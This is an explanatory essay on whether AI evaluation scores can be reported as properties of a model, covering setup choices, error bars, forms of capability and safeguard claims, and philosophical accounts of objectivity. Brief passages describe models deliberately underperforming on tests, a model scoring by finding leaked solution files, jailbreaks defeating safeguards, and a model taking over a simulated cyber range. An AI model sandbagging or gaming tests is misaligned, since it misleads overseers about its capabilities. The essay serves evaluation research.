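# When an AI Evaluation Result Can Be Reported as a Property of the Model: Robustness across Prompts, Elicitation Methods and Evaluators

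## What an AI evaluation measures and what can vary

In an AI evaluation, evaluators give a model a set of tasks, score its output and combine the scores into a figure, usually a percentage. Most evaluations today test large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text or computer code. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that many evaluators share. Companies publish benchmark results when they release a model, governments run their own evaluations, and public leaderboards rank models by their scores.

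Strictly, an evaluation score describes a model together with its setup, meaning everything else that produced the score: the wording of the prompt, the software and tools, the time or money allowed, and the marking method. Reports often omit the setup and attribute the score to the model alone, as in "model M can fix 62% of software faults". A statement like this about the model itself is a property claim. Whether a score can support a property claim depends on how much the score would have changed if the evaluator had made other reasonable choices about the setup.

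### One item, start to finish

In a hypothetical benchmark, a model must fix 200 programming bugs. One is in a short function that checks whether a hotel room is free. The function wrongly reports a conflict when one guest leaves on the day the next arrives.

The evaluator has already made a choice by including this item. The 200 faults are a small sample of the possible ones, and another evaluator might have picked harder faults or a different programming language. The medium can vary too. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a template for documenting evaluations, separates a capability from the means of testing it, since an evaluator can test reasoning with written puzzles or with pictures.

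Next, the evaluator puts the task into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The wording might be "Fix this function" or a complaint from the front desk. The prompt may also include worked examples or an instruction to reason before answering. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement, lists such changes, including the order of the worked examples, among those that can alter a ranking of models.

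An evaluation result can also depend on the model's settings and on the provider that runs it. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, and reasoning effort controls how long the model works before answering. Safeguards, which make a model refuse harmful requests, may be on or off. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to document these settings and the provider. Two providers can run the same model with different limits on the length of text or at different numerical precision, and its abilities can differ materially between them. A temperature of zero does not remove chance, because the way a provider batches requests can still change the output.

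The model could return new code for the hotel function in a single reply. The evaluator could also place it in a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory, retries and a control loop, so that it can run the function, read the error and try again. A budget limits how long it can continue, measured in tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), attempts, hours or dollars. Inspect, the evaluation software of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides an evaluation into a dataset, a solver that produces the answers and a scorer that grades them. UK AISI recommends writing tasks that work with any solver, so that users can experiment with different strategies. The same model may then get a different score on the same dataset with each solver.

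A grader then scores the repair. A program could run it against hidden tests. A language model could also use a rubric (a written marking scheme) to judge whether the new code is readable. An experienced programmer might reject a fix that works only for the dates in the tests. These graders will not always agree, so the International Network advises evaluators to check a language-model grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

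The evaluator must also choose how to turn repeated attempts into a score for each item. If the model succeeds on one of four attempts, the item scores 0.25 under the mean, 1 under pass@4 (which gives credit if any of the four attempts succeeds), and 0 under a rule that requires success on most attempts. The evaluator then averages the 200 item scores to get the headline figure, here 62%, or 124 faults repaired.

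With three defensible options at each of these six stages (items, prompt, settings, harness and budget, grader, aggregation), an evaluation has 729 possible setups, and the evaluator has usually run one of them. Each kind of condition that can vary is called a facet.

Readers often cannot find out which setup produced a result. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the run. Careful papers also leave out details. AgentBench scored highest in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), and its paper gives the temperature and the weighting of its eight environments but omits the random seed, the date of the evaluation and the software that ran the open models.

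### Capability, propensity and safety

A capability evaluation measures how well a model performs certain tasks. The set of 200 faults is one example. A safety evaluation tests whether a model could or would cause harm, such as by giving a stranger instructions for making a weapon. A test of skill at breaking into computer networks is both, because "capability" describes what a test measures and "safety" describes the reason for running it.

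Safety evaluations often concern propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes this from capability: capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. For example, being able to write a convincing lie is a capability, while how often a model lies to its users is a propensity. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can use to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act for the most advanced models, lists the two separately as sources of risk. It lists offensive cyber skill as a capability and a tendency to "hallucinate" (to produce false statements) as a propensity.

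Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, make the difference mathematical. For capability they start from a standard model in educational testing, in which the chance of success on an item is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the capability of the system, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is how sharply the success rate falls as items get harder. A more capable system is always more likely to succeed on a given item. The formula also shows why a percentage is a poor way to state a capability, since it depends on the difficulty of the items too. With a = 1, a model whose capability is half a unit above the difficulty of the items succeeds on 62% of them. On items one unit harder, the same model succeeds on 38%.

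For a propensity, they multiply in a second curve that falls as θ passes an upper limit, so success is likely only when θ is within a band. Their example is a system that prefers red to blue and must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it fail, but if the blue pot holds $200, it takes a much stronger preference. Better arithmetic would not prevent the failure, because the preference causes it.

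### Four qualities of a result

In measurement, reliability means that a procedure gives consistent readings of the same thing. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, an example from the Stanford AIMS Lab, is reliable but wrong. In safety-critical engineering, reliability means that the system itself performs as required. Researchers at Princeton University used this sense in comments to the US government on evaluation practice, which drew on a study that applied twelve reliability metrics from that field to 14 models. A coding assistant that crashes every third day is unreliable in this sense, even if an evaluator measures the crashes consistently.

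A result is robust to a named facet if it stays the same, within a stated margin, when that facet changes. Suppose the evaluator has set a margin of three percentage points, and the model then repairs 62% of the faults under the curt prompt and 61% under the front desk's complaint. The result is robust to that rewording, but it may not be robust to a change of grader.

A result is reproducible if a second evaluator gets a consistent answer using the same items, code and conditions. For example, another laboratory might rerun the 200 faults and report 63%.

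A score is valid if it supports the interpretation placed on it. Suppose the model reached 62% by finding solution files that the evaluator had left in the test environment, a kind of cheating that the International Network warns about. The score could be reproducible and steady across prompts and still be no evidence that the model is good at repairing code. The European Commission distinguishes internal validity, which is accuracy within the test, from external validity, which is whether the result can be used as a guide to behaviour outside the test.

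### From "scored 62%" to "can do 62%"

"Model M scored 62% in this setup" describes a past result, and it is true if the log is accurate. "Model M can do 62% of such tasks" is a broader claim in two ways. It extends the figure from the 200 faults tested to all similar faults and, because it doesn't mention the setup, to prompts, harnesses and graders that nobody tried.

Yet people need the broader claim. Companies that sign the code undertake to define levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, and to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. No developer defines such a level as a score under one particular prompt and budget. The reports that companies send to the EU's AI Office describe the model's capabilities and propensities. The code also uses "model" broadly, to include versions with different tools and safeguards, so applying a score from one version in one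 harness to the "model" requires a large generalization.

Buyers are in a similar position. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards agency, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. A hotel chain choosing a coding assistant will write its own prompts and set its own spending limit, so the evaluator's setup is useful to it only as a clue to how the model will perform in the chain's setup. Researchers who compare models across laboratories, or track progress over years, depend on the claim that a result is a property of the model whenever the scores come from different setups.

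### What an ordinary confidence interval leaves out

Some reports print error bars, and it is tempting to read them as covering the whole distance from the score to the property. They cover part of it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an unseen, infinite population of similar questions. When each item scores 0 or 1, the standard error (roughly, the typical gap between the observed share and the share over that whole population) is

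SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 62% on 200 items, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38/200) = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 55% to 69%.

The 3.4 points include random variation in which faults the evaluator drew and in how the model answered on that run. The evaluator can reduce the second kind by running every item several times and averaging. Both kinds shrink as the number of items grows.

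The formula also assumes that the items are independent. If the 200 faults came from 20 programs, ten from each, and the model always repaired either all the faults in a program or none, the evaluator would effectively have 20 observations, and the standard error would be 10.9 points. Real benchmarks are less extreme, but Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Error of this kind can change rankings. *evalci* (2026), the paper on a statistics library of that name, reports that in a re-analysis of one public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

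The right error interval also depends on which tasks the claim covers. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's 2026 guidance on statistical models, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. The usual interval includes the error that comes from sampling tasks by chance. It handles that error correctly for a claim about similar tasks in general, but it is too wide for a claim about only these 200 faults.

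The confidence interval covers only variation among tasks because its standard error is calculated from the spread among the 200 scores. All 200 came from the same prompt, harness and grader, so the spread doesn't include any variation from changing these. If a stricter grader rejected one in ten of the repairs that the first grader accepted, the score would fall from 62% to about 56%. That is just inside the interval of 55% to 69%, but only by chance, since the interval doesn't allow for a change of grader. With 20,000 items, the interval would have been 61.3% to 62.7%, and 56% would be far outside it. More items give a more exact estimate of the model's score with this prompt and grader, but no information about its score with others. An interval that covers prompts and graders requires runs with several of each and a formula with a term for each source of variation.

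Published scores give some idea of how often differences in setup could matter. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party, which leaves nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Some of those differences are due to chance, since the organisations ran their evaluations separately, but error bars computed within a single setup can't show how much of the rest came from differences between setups.

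## Which claim the result is meant to support

How robust a result has to be depends on the logical form of the claim it is meant to support, such as whether the claim is about what a model can do or what it usually does. Suppose an evaluator gives a model the hotel-booking fault in twelve setups, and the model repairs it in only one. That repair shows that the model can fix the fault, but on this evidence it is false that the model usually does.

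Anyone making a claim about a model also needs to specify the range of prompts, elicitation methods, graders and evaluators over which the claim is meant to hold. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, through prompting, tools, a larger budget or further training. How to justify the range is a separate problem. Once the range is set, most claims about models take one of five forms.

| Claim | Meaning | One success | One failure | A mixed pattern |
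|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can" | The model succeeds in at least one setup in the range | Proves the claim, if valid | Leaves it open | Proves it |
| "Cannot" | The model fails in every setup in the range | Refutes the claim, if valid | Gives weak support | Refutes it |
| "Usually does" | The success rate over a stated distribution of setups is above a stated level | Proves almost nothing | Proves almost nothing | Gives an estimate of the rate |
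| "A is better than B" | A outscores B in every setup in the range | (A leads) Shows the order in that setup | (B leads) Refutes a general order | The order depends on the setup |
| "The safeguards hold" | No attack within a stated budget succeeds | (An attack works) Refutes the claim | (An attack fails) Gives weak support | Refutes it |

### Why one success can outweigh many failures

One valid success, meaning one not due to cheating or luck, is enough to show that a model can do a task, however many other prompts fail. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, describes a statistical model from educational testing that shows how much luck matters. A test-taker who has the skills for an item answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip, and one who lacks them answers correctly with probability g, the chance of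 a lucky guess. By Bayes' rule, a success multiplies the odds that the test-taker has the skills by (1 − s)/g, and a failure multiplies them by s/(1 − g).

On a question with four options, g is 0.25. If s is 0.1, one correct answer multiplies the odds that the model has the skill by only 3.6. For the hotel function, g might be 0.001, since it is hard to write a working program by accident. Suppose the setups are so poor that a capable model fails nine times in ten. A success still multiplies the odds by 100, while a failure cuts them by only a tenth. After one success and eleven failures, the odds are about 32 times their starting value. As g approaches zero, the number of failures that one success can outweigh grows without limit.

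A model's errors often come from how the test is set up. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format but may still show the relevant skill in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

Trying many setups makes it more likely that at least one will succeed by luck. A model that guesses on ten four-option questions gets seven or more right about 0.35% of the time. If it guesses independently in each of 60 setups, the chance of at least one such score is 19%. An evaluator who finds one good setup among many should rerun it on new items before reporting that the model can do the task.

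### A "can" claim with its conditions

In December 2026 UK AISI published a result that shows how much a "can" claim depends on its conditions. UK AISI describes its cyber ranges as simulated networks for measuring whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the hardest of them, Zero Energy, as the network of a fictional research company, with no planted route for an attacker to find. The goal was administrative control of the company's research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, its predecessor GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

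AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and the internet connection. The network was small, with automated protection on its machines but no human or AI security team responding to alarms. One group of Windows security features was off, and the systems lacked the patches issued from September 2026 onwards. A setup error also gave the models access to internal systems from the start, although they had no login credentials. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, and cost $168.

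The result supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can, at a typical cost of $168, take control of a small, hardened, simulated company network that nobody is actively defending, when its safeguards are off and it starts inside the network. It doesn't show that the model could have got in from outside, because no run started there. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

A success like this sets a lower bound on capability. AISI described the results as minimum capabilities and thought the true level was probably higher, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, accept lower bounds as conclusive but add that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another. The bound holds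 for anyone with a better harness or a larger budget on the same network, because they could use AISI's method, but it may not hold on a harder network. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned, in Help Net Security's account, that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

### Sixty failures and a "cannot" claim

A "cannot" claim covers every setup in the range, and an evaluator can run only some of them. Suppose the evaluator draws 60 at random and the model fails in all 60. If a share p of the setups in the range would work, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

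p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

The 95% upper bound on the share of working setups is therefore about 5%. (A shortcut, the "rule of three", is to divide 3 by the number of trials.)

The claim that a model "cannot" do a task is true only if no setup works. If 1% of setups work, 60 random draws miss all of them 55% of the time, and a user who makes 300 draws has a 95% chance of hitting at least one. Skilled users read the errors, keep what helped and copy tricks from other people instead of drawing at random, so they may find a setup that only one random draw in a million would hit.

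The 60 draws also leave out any method the evaluator hadn't thought of. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from a test of models' ability to exploit a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws in the original evaluation. With a new harness from another project, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. Sixty rewordings of the prompt in the original harness could not have included that setup.

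Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, because no principled method shows when elicitation is complete. This seems right for the claim that no setup would elicit the capability, though a failed search by a strong team is better evidence than one by a weak team. They accept that evaluations could in principle support a narrower claim about misuse, such as "no attacker with these resources can do this with the model". To support that claim, evaluators must be better than the attackers at finding what the model can do. Evaluators can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it (train it further on the task). Those advantages shrink if an attacker steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produced.

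Harm by an AI system acting on its own is harder to assess, because it is no longer enough for evaluators to search more thoroughly than human attackers would. The system might use abilities that no person had managed to draw out. It might also deliberately underperform on the test, which researchers call sandbagging.

Often the evidence doesn't support a claim that a model can do something or a claim that it can't. OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that its model Astra, then unreleased, had the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model can reach this level by devising and carrying out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI could no longer claim that Astra was below this level, though it did not assert that Astra had reached it. The company scaled up its safeguard testing without waiting for proof.

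### Rates and rankings

To claim that a model "usually does" something, the evaluator has to say which setups count and how much weight each one gets. Suppose the model repairs the fault in 45 of 60 trials, or 75%. It succeeded in 36 of the 40 trials with a curt prompt (90%) and in 9 of the 20 with the front desk's complaint (45%). A company whose staff write only complaints should expect 45%. The 75% figure is correct for users who send two curt prompts for every complaint, and perhaps no user does.

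A set of runs can show that a model can complete a task without showing that it usually does. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish an earlier AISI range, but UK AISI recorded success in only 3 of its 10 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which supports a high success rate, because a true rate below about 78% would produce 12 straight successes less than 5% of the time. However, every run used the same network and starting position, so the rate applies only to repeats of that setup.

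UK AISI states the conditions behind a success rate more fully when it estimates time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that it completes at a given success rate. AISI specifies the success rate (80%), the set of tasks and the token budget (2.5 million). The estimates for the strongest models still have wide upper error bars, because those models succeed almost every time on the longest tasks in the set.

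*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI security, gives both kinds of figure. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once, which is a count of "can" results. On longer scenarios, its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Irregular also found GPT-6 Astra ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on all three of its test suites. This supports the claim that Astra is better more strongly than a large lead on a single suite would, but it doesn't show that another evaluator would find the same order. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, so those give no information about the order. The claim can hold even if the scores change, since a stricter grader might take ten points off both models without changing their order. If one harness reversed the order, the general claim that Astra is better would be false, but Astra might still be better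 on average over a stated distribution of harnesses.

Whether the two models should get the same prompt depends on the claim being made. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue that identical conditions can hold back one model more than another, so a fair comparison of capabilities uses the conditions in which each model does best. Separate prompts therefore suit a claim about what each model can do. The developers of HELM, a widely used benchmark framework, kept the prompts the same and treated them as part of the user's behaviour. This approach suits a claim about what users will get if they write to both models in the same way.

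### Safeguards and OpenAI's three claims

The claim that a model's safeguards hold means that attackers cannot get past them, and it is worth testing only if it includes a limit on the attackers' resources. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports that UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025 and that all of them were still vulnerable to jailbreaks (techniques for overriding safeguards). The claim was therefore false for every model tested if no such limit is set.

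A budget also makes partial success easier to interpret. If each attempt costs an attacker $50 and 2% of attempts succeed, the expected cost of a success is $2,500. An attacker with $500 can make ten attempts and has an 18% chance of at least one success. An unqualified claim that the safeguards hold against a $500 attacker would therefore be false, and the report would have to give the 18% chance instead.

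OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, sets out three claims and the harness that each requires:

- **A system can complete tasks of a certain type.** The evaluator should use the strongest credible setup, with the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use.
- **One system outperforms another.** The tasks, scoring and budget should be the same for both. The evaluator can use one shared harness or a fixed set of standard harnesses, chosen in advance.
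- **A system's safeguards are sufficient.** The harness should support the strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of adversary, within a defined budget.

A safeguard test whose harness uses only simple prompts supports only a claim about simple prompts, while one with too large a budget can exaggerate the danger. For capability, OpenAI asks evaluators to report a lower bound if they have pushed elicitation as far as is feasible and performance is still improving. This is reasonable, since a score shows that the model can do at least that well. But the same document lists estimating a "capability ceiling" among the claims a report might make, and a lower bound doesn't establish a ceiling, even when the evaluator has no other elicitation methods to try.

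OpenAI's scheme has no separate entry for "usually does", the form most propensity claims take. A footnote says the document does not try to resolve how outside evaluators should test claims about propensity or misalignment. It also says that a harness built for longer tasks may change the unintended behaviour evaluators need to watch for.

Using the strongest setup would not fill this gap. A prompt designed to provoke a lie can't show how often a model lies to ordinary users. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) make this objection to current tests of propensity in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*. They argue that adversarial prompts sample a tiny region of the possible contexts, and that the results can't distinguish common behaviour from behaviour that appears only under contrived provocation.

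### What a capability is

Harding and Sharadin think that most machine-learning researchers already understand "can" in roughly the one-setup sense, in which a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some background conditions. They consider this too generous. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without doing any addition.

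Harding and Sharadin's alternative is a conditional analysis, in which a model has a capability if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". A model tries to add if addition is the best explanation of its output, so trying doesn't require a will or an intention. They offer a behavioural test for this. The output should change if the evaluator replaces 23 with 24, but not if the evaluator replaces "+" with "plus". An answer of 57 that the model gives because it was told to fails the test, because it doesn't change with the numbers.

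The evaluator then discards every output that wasn't an attempt. If a model refuses 50 of 60 requests and succeeds in 9 of the other 10, the relevant rate is 9 in 10, although 10 attempts are weak evidence. On this view, safety training usually leaves a harmful capability in place and makes the model try less often. Even the claim that a model "can" do something then requires some robustness. If a model gives the right answer with "+" but not with "plus", it may not have been attempting addition, so the evaluator needs to test a few small variations around even a single working setup.

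Harding and Sharadin describe a counterexample to their own analysis. Safety training might be so thorough that no prompt could get a model to try to write hate speech. The model might still succeed if it tried, yet it seems wrong to say that it can write hate speech. Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised this problem for similar accounts of human ability in the 1960s. One reply is that a model can do something only if an action that would lead to success is practically available to it, with availability measured by how probable the output is. Philosophers disagree about whether this reply works. For evaluators the case is mostly hypothetical, because to identify such a model they would first have to prove that no prompt works.

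In practice, the behavioural test also doesn't suit every task. In translation, any change to the text may call for a different translation, so there may be no irrelevant change to try.

Voudouris and colleagues offer a rival account, in which capabilities are dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. Just as an engineer measures fragility by finding the force at which the glass breaks, they argue, an evaluator should measure skill at arithmetic by finding how the chance of a correct answer changes with the number of steps or digits. The capability is the whole relationship between demands and success, and a propensity is a similar relationship between incentives and behaviour. They compare reporting an average benchmark score to dipping eight improvised indicators, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand, into a cup of tea and reporting the temperature as 62.5% because five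 of them react. But their method requires evaluators to say in advance which features make a task difficult, and Voudouris and colleagues concede that no mature theory of this exists for AI systems.

Some technical papers instead define a capability by an average or a threshold. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a capability is present if average performance over a distribution of questions and prompts stays above a baseline and persists under small rewordings. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires the probability of success within a computing budget to be above a threshold, to exclude lucky guesses.

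These definitions can give different results for the model that repaired the hotel fault in one setup out of twelve. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, it has the capability if it succeeds reliably in that setup. Under the definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, its average over the twelve may be too low for it to count as having the capability, which the paper would call "latent" if prompting can bring it out. An evaluator worried about misuse needs to know about the one working setup, because an attacker will use whatever works. A buyer such as the hotel chain needs the average over its own prompts.

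## Objectivity as universality and the choice of conditions

An attacker and a hotel chain need claims about different ranges of conditions, and someone has to justify each range. Philosophers face a similar problem when they ask what makes a finding objective. One long-standing answer is that a finding is objective if everyone who checks it, by any sound method, would confirm it. On this view, a score reflects a property of the model if other competent evaluators would get the same score with other prompts and graders. This answer is incomplete until someone specifies which evaluators and methods count.

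### From Kant to Nozick

Immanuel Kant's *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics* (1783) distinguishes two kinds of judgment based on the senses. "The room is warm" is a judgment of perception. It reports how the room feels to one person at one moment, and that person doesn't expect everyone to agree. "The air is elastic", meant as a fact about air, is a judgment of experience. Anyone who makes it expects that everyone else, at any time, would have to agree under the same circumstances.

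Kant held that objective validity and necessary universal validity are interchangeable. He argued that if a judgment agrees with an object, all other judgments that agree with the object must also agree with each other. Conversely, if everyone's judgments have to agree, he thought the only possible reason was that they all refer to the same object. Evaluators rely on this converse argument when they treat agreement between tests as evidence of a property of the model.

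Kant required agreement only "under the same circumstances", so if a second evaluator allows a tenth of the budget and gets a lower score, the two results don't conflict. Kant also denied that repeated agreement is enough. However often people have seen a stone grow warm in sunshine, they have only observed that the two go together. Their judgment becomes objective when they add the idea of a cause and judge that the sun warms the stone. One can accept this point without Kant's wider theory of the mind. If twenty evaluators all get 62%, the cause could be the model's skill or a leaked set of answers, and only the skill would justify a claim about what the model can do.

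In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1942) treated universality as a rule of conduct for scientists. The norm he called universalism requires them to judge every claim by "preestablished impersonal criteria", regardless of the race, nationality, religion or class of the person making it. Merton remarked that no Nuremberg decree could invalidate the Haber process, a method of making ammonia developed by a chemist from a Jewish family. He knew that scientists break the rule, as when German, French and British scholars accused each other's scientists of dishonesty and incompetence during the First World War. But he argued that an accusation of national bias makes sense only if people already accept that science should be free of it.

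Merton's impersonal criteria require a developer's evaluation score for its own AI model to pass the same checks as a critic's. The criteria must also be preestablished, so that nobody can choose the checks after seeing whose claim the results support.

Robert Nozick stated the idea in its most general form in *Invariances* (2001), defining an objective fact as one that is "invariant under all admissible transformations". For example, a bottle's shape is invariant when someone carries it across a room or turns it, but its location changes when it is carried. According to Colin McGinn's review in The New York Review of Books, Nozick wanted invariance to explain three marks of objective facts: people can reach them by different routes, people can agree about them, and they hold whatever anyone believes or wants.

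Temperature scales show why the choice of quantity matters. A room at 20°C is also at 68°F, so the number 20 is not an objective fact about the room. But the ratio between two temperature differences is the same on both scales. A rise from 20°C to 40°C is twice a rise from 10°C to 20°C, and in Fahrenheit the rises are 36 and 18 degrees. Evaluation scores can behave similarly. The stricter grader rejects one in ten of the repairs previously accepted, which lowers one model's score from 62% to about 56%. Rejecting the same share of another model's repairs would lower its score from 50% to 45%. The gap would shrink from 12 points to about 11, but the ratio of the scores would stay the same, so a claim about the ratio could still hold under the stricter grader.

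### Reutlinger's definition

Reutlinger (2021), in *Objectivity as Independence*, finds three faults in Nozick's account. Nozick illustrates invariance with examples but never defines it. He takes nearly all his detailed examples from physics, and he puts no limit on which facts may vary, which makes objectivity too easy to achieve. For example, Reutlinger's political convictions would stay the same if a grain of sand moved on Mars, but that doesn't make them objective.

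Reutlinger's replacement applies to evidence and leaves aside what exists independently of minds. He starts with counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if things were different. Fact A depends on fact B if A would hold with B but not without it, and is independent of B if A would hold either way. For example, a score of 62% is independent of the curt prompt "Fix this function" if the model would score 62% with or without that prompt.

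"Without it" is vague because the evaluator could replace the curt prompt with many things. A statement of independence therefore needs a contrast class, a list of the relevant alternatives. The list might contain the curt prompt and the front desk's complaint, or twenty wordings.

To keep out the grain of sand, Reutlinger restricts what may vary to the scientists who gather the evidence and the methods they use. His definition then has two conditions. Evidence is objective, relative to a given contrast class of scientists and methods, if and only if

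1. it is counterfactually independent of the scientists or of the methods they use, and
2. there is no evidence of defeaters, meaning facts that undermine the apparent agreement or disagreement.

A defeater can undermine either an agreement or a disagreement between results. In one of Reutlinger's examples, a scientist hears that a colleague has replicated her result, then learns that the colleague's method is known to be highly unreliable, so the agreement was luck. In another, a replication fails, but the scientist discovers that a company with an interest in the failure funded the replication and that the second team left out relevant data. She can disregard the failure, though her own result still needs a successful replication. In an AI evaluation, a leaked answer file would defeat an agreement between two laboratories, and a broken tool that stopped the model from running its code would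 defeat a disagreement.

Reutlinger shows that three familiar ideas of objectivity differ only in their contrast classes. In the table, S1 and S2 are laboratories, M1 and M2 are methods, and F1 and F2 are personal or social features, such as nationality or funding source.

| Kind of objectivity | Contrast class | What it requires of the 62% |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | S1, S2 | A second laboratory using the same method would also get 62% |
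| Robustness | S1, S2, M1, M2 | A second laboratory using its own prompts and grader would get 62% or an equivalent result |
| Universalism | Either class above, plus F1, F2 | The result would be the same if the developer funded one laboratory and a critic funded the other |

The definition also allows some comparisons of degree. Suppose one evaluator gets a stable score across ten prompts, and another gets a stable score across the same ten prompts and three graders. The second result is independent of more conditions, since its contrast class contains that of the first. If a third evaluator varied only the graders, that result could not be ranked directly against the first. A result that is robust across 30 conditions is therefore not automatically better than one that is robust across 10.

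### Which changes are admissible

Reutlinger requires scientists to choose a relevant contrast class but gives no general method for choosing it. McGinn raises the same difficulty about Nozick's transformations. Moving a bottle changes its position but not its shape, and denting it changes its shape but not its position, so invariance alone gives no reason to call only the shape objective.

Physicists have a partial answer. John Earman, in *Laws, Symmetry, and Symmetry Breaking*, argues that a genuine physical quantity must stay the same under any transformation that, according to the theory, only changes how a situation is described. In electromagnetism, the electric and magnetic fields meet this condition, but the potentials (quantities used to calculate the fields) don't, because many different values of them describe the same physical situation. Earman concedes that the condition is useless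 without a way to identify these transformations, but the equations of most theories in modern physics provide one.

The idea of one situation under several descriptions applies well to prompts, which can give a model the same task in different words. But evaluators have no equations for deciding when two prompts describe the same task, and the choice is partly a matter of convention. Sebastian Lutz and Stephan Hartmann make a related point in the symposium by Nounou, Dorato and colleagues (2010), *A new perspective on objectivity and conventionalism*. One can describe the furniture in a student's office as a chair and a desk or as a set of legs, surfaces and backs, and the changes that count as preserving its structure depend on the description. They add that the more changes one allows, the fewer features stay the same under all of them. A company that wants to call its result robust therefore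 has a reason to allow few changes, while its critics have the opposite incentive.

The claim itself can largely determine which changes in conditions are admissible. A change is admissible if it keeps the task the same and lies within the range of conditions the claim covers. The task stays the same if the same answers would be correct and the model gets the same relevant information. For example, "Fix this function" can be replaced with "Please repair the function below", but not with "Fix this function, which wrongly treats the day of departure as occupied", because that gives the model the diagnosis. Rewriting the hotel function in another programming language also changes the task, because a different repair is then correct.

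Some changes keep the task the same but fall outside the range. A prompt in Finnish is irrelevant to a claim about a hotel chain whose staff write in English. A budget of $500 per fault is irrelevant if the chain will spend at most $2, but it may be relevant to a claim about what a well-funded attacker can do with the same model.

The front desk's complaint is a harder case, because it may describe a symptom that "Fix this function" leaves out. The two prompts set the same task if the model is meant to repair the function from whatever report the staff supply, but different tasks if it is meant to find the fault without any description of the symptom. The choice between these definitions can't be settled by facts about the model. The evaluator has to choose one and publish it, so that readers can see whether it suits their own use.

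Invariance can also be trivial even when the changes are admissible. An evaluator could run fifty prompts that differ only in the number of blank lines and report that the score is robust across them. Reutlinger's restriction doesn't exclude this, because the prompts are part of the method. *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) offers a better guide. It argues that the usual formal accounts of diverse evidence are unsatisfactory, and proposes that a new method adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation of the results so far. The 62% might be due to a lenient grader, to repairs that the model had memorised, or to a wording it had often met in training. A stricter grader, a set of unpublished faults and the front desk's complaint would each test one of these explanations, but the fifty prompts would test none of them.

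This approach depends on someone thinking of the rival explanations. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) also examines its limits where scientists compare theoretical models instead of running experiments. Evaluations are closer to experiments, so the approach still seems a sensible way to choose conditions.

### When methods agree, and when they conflict

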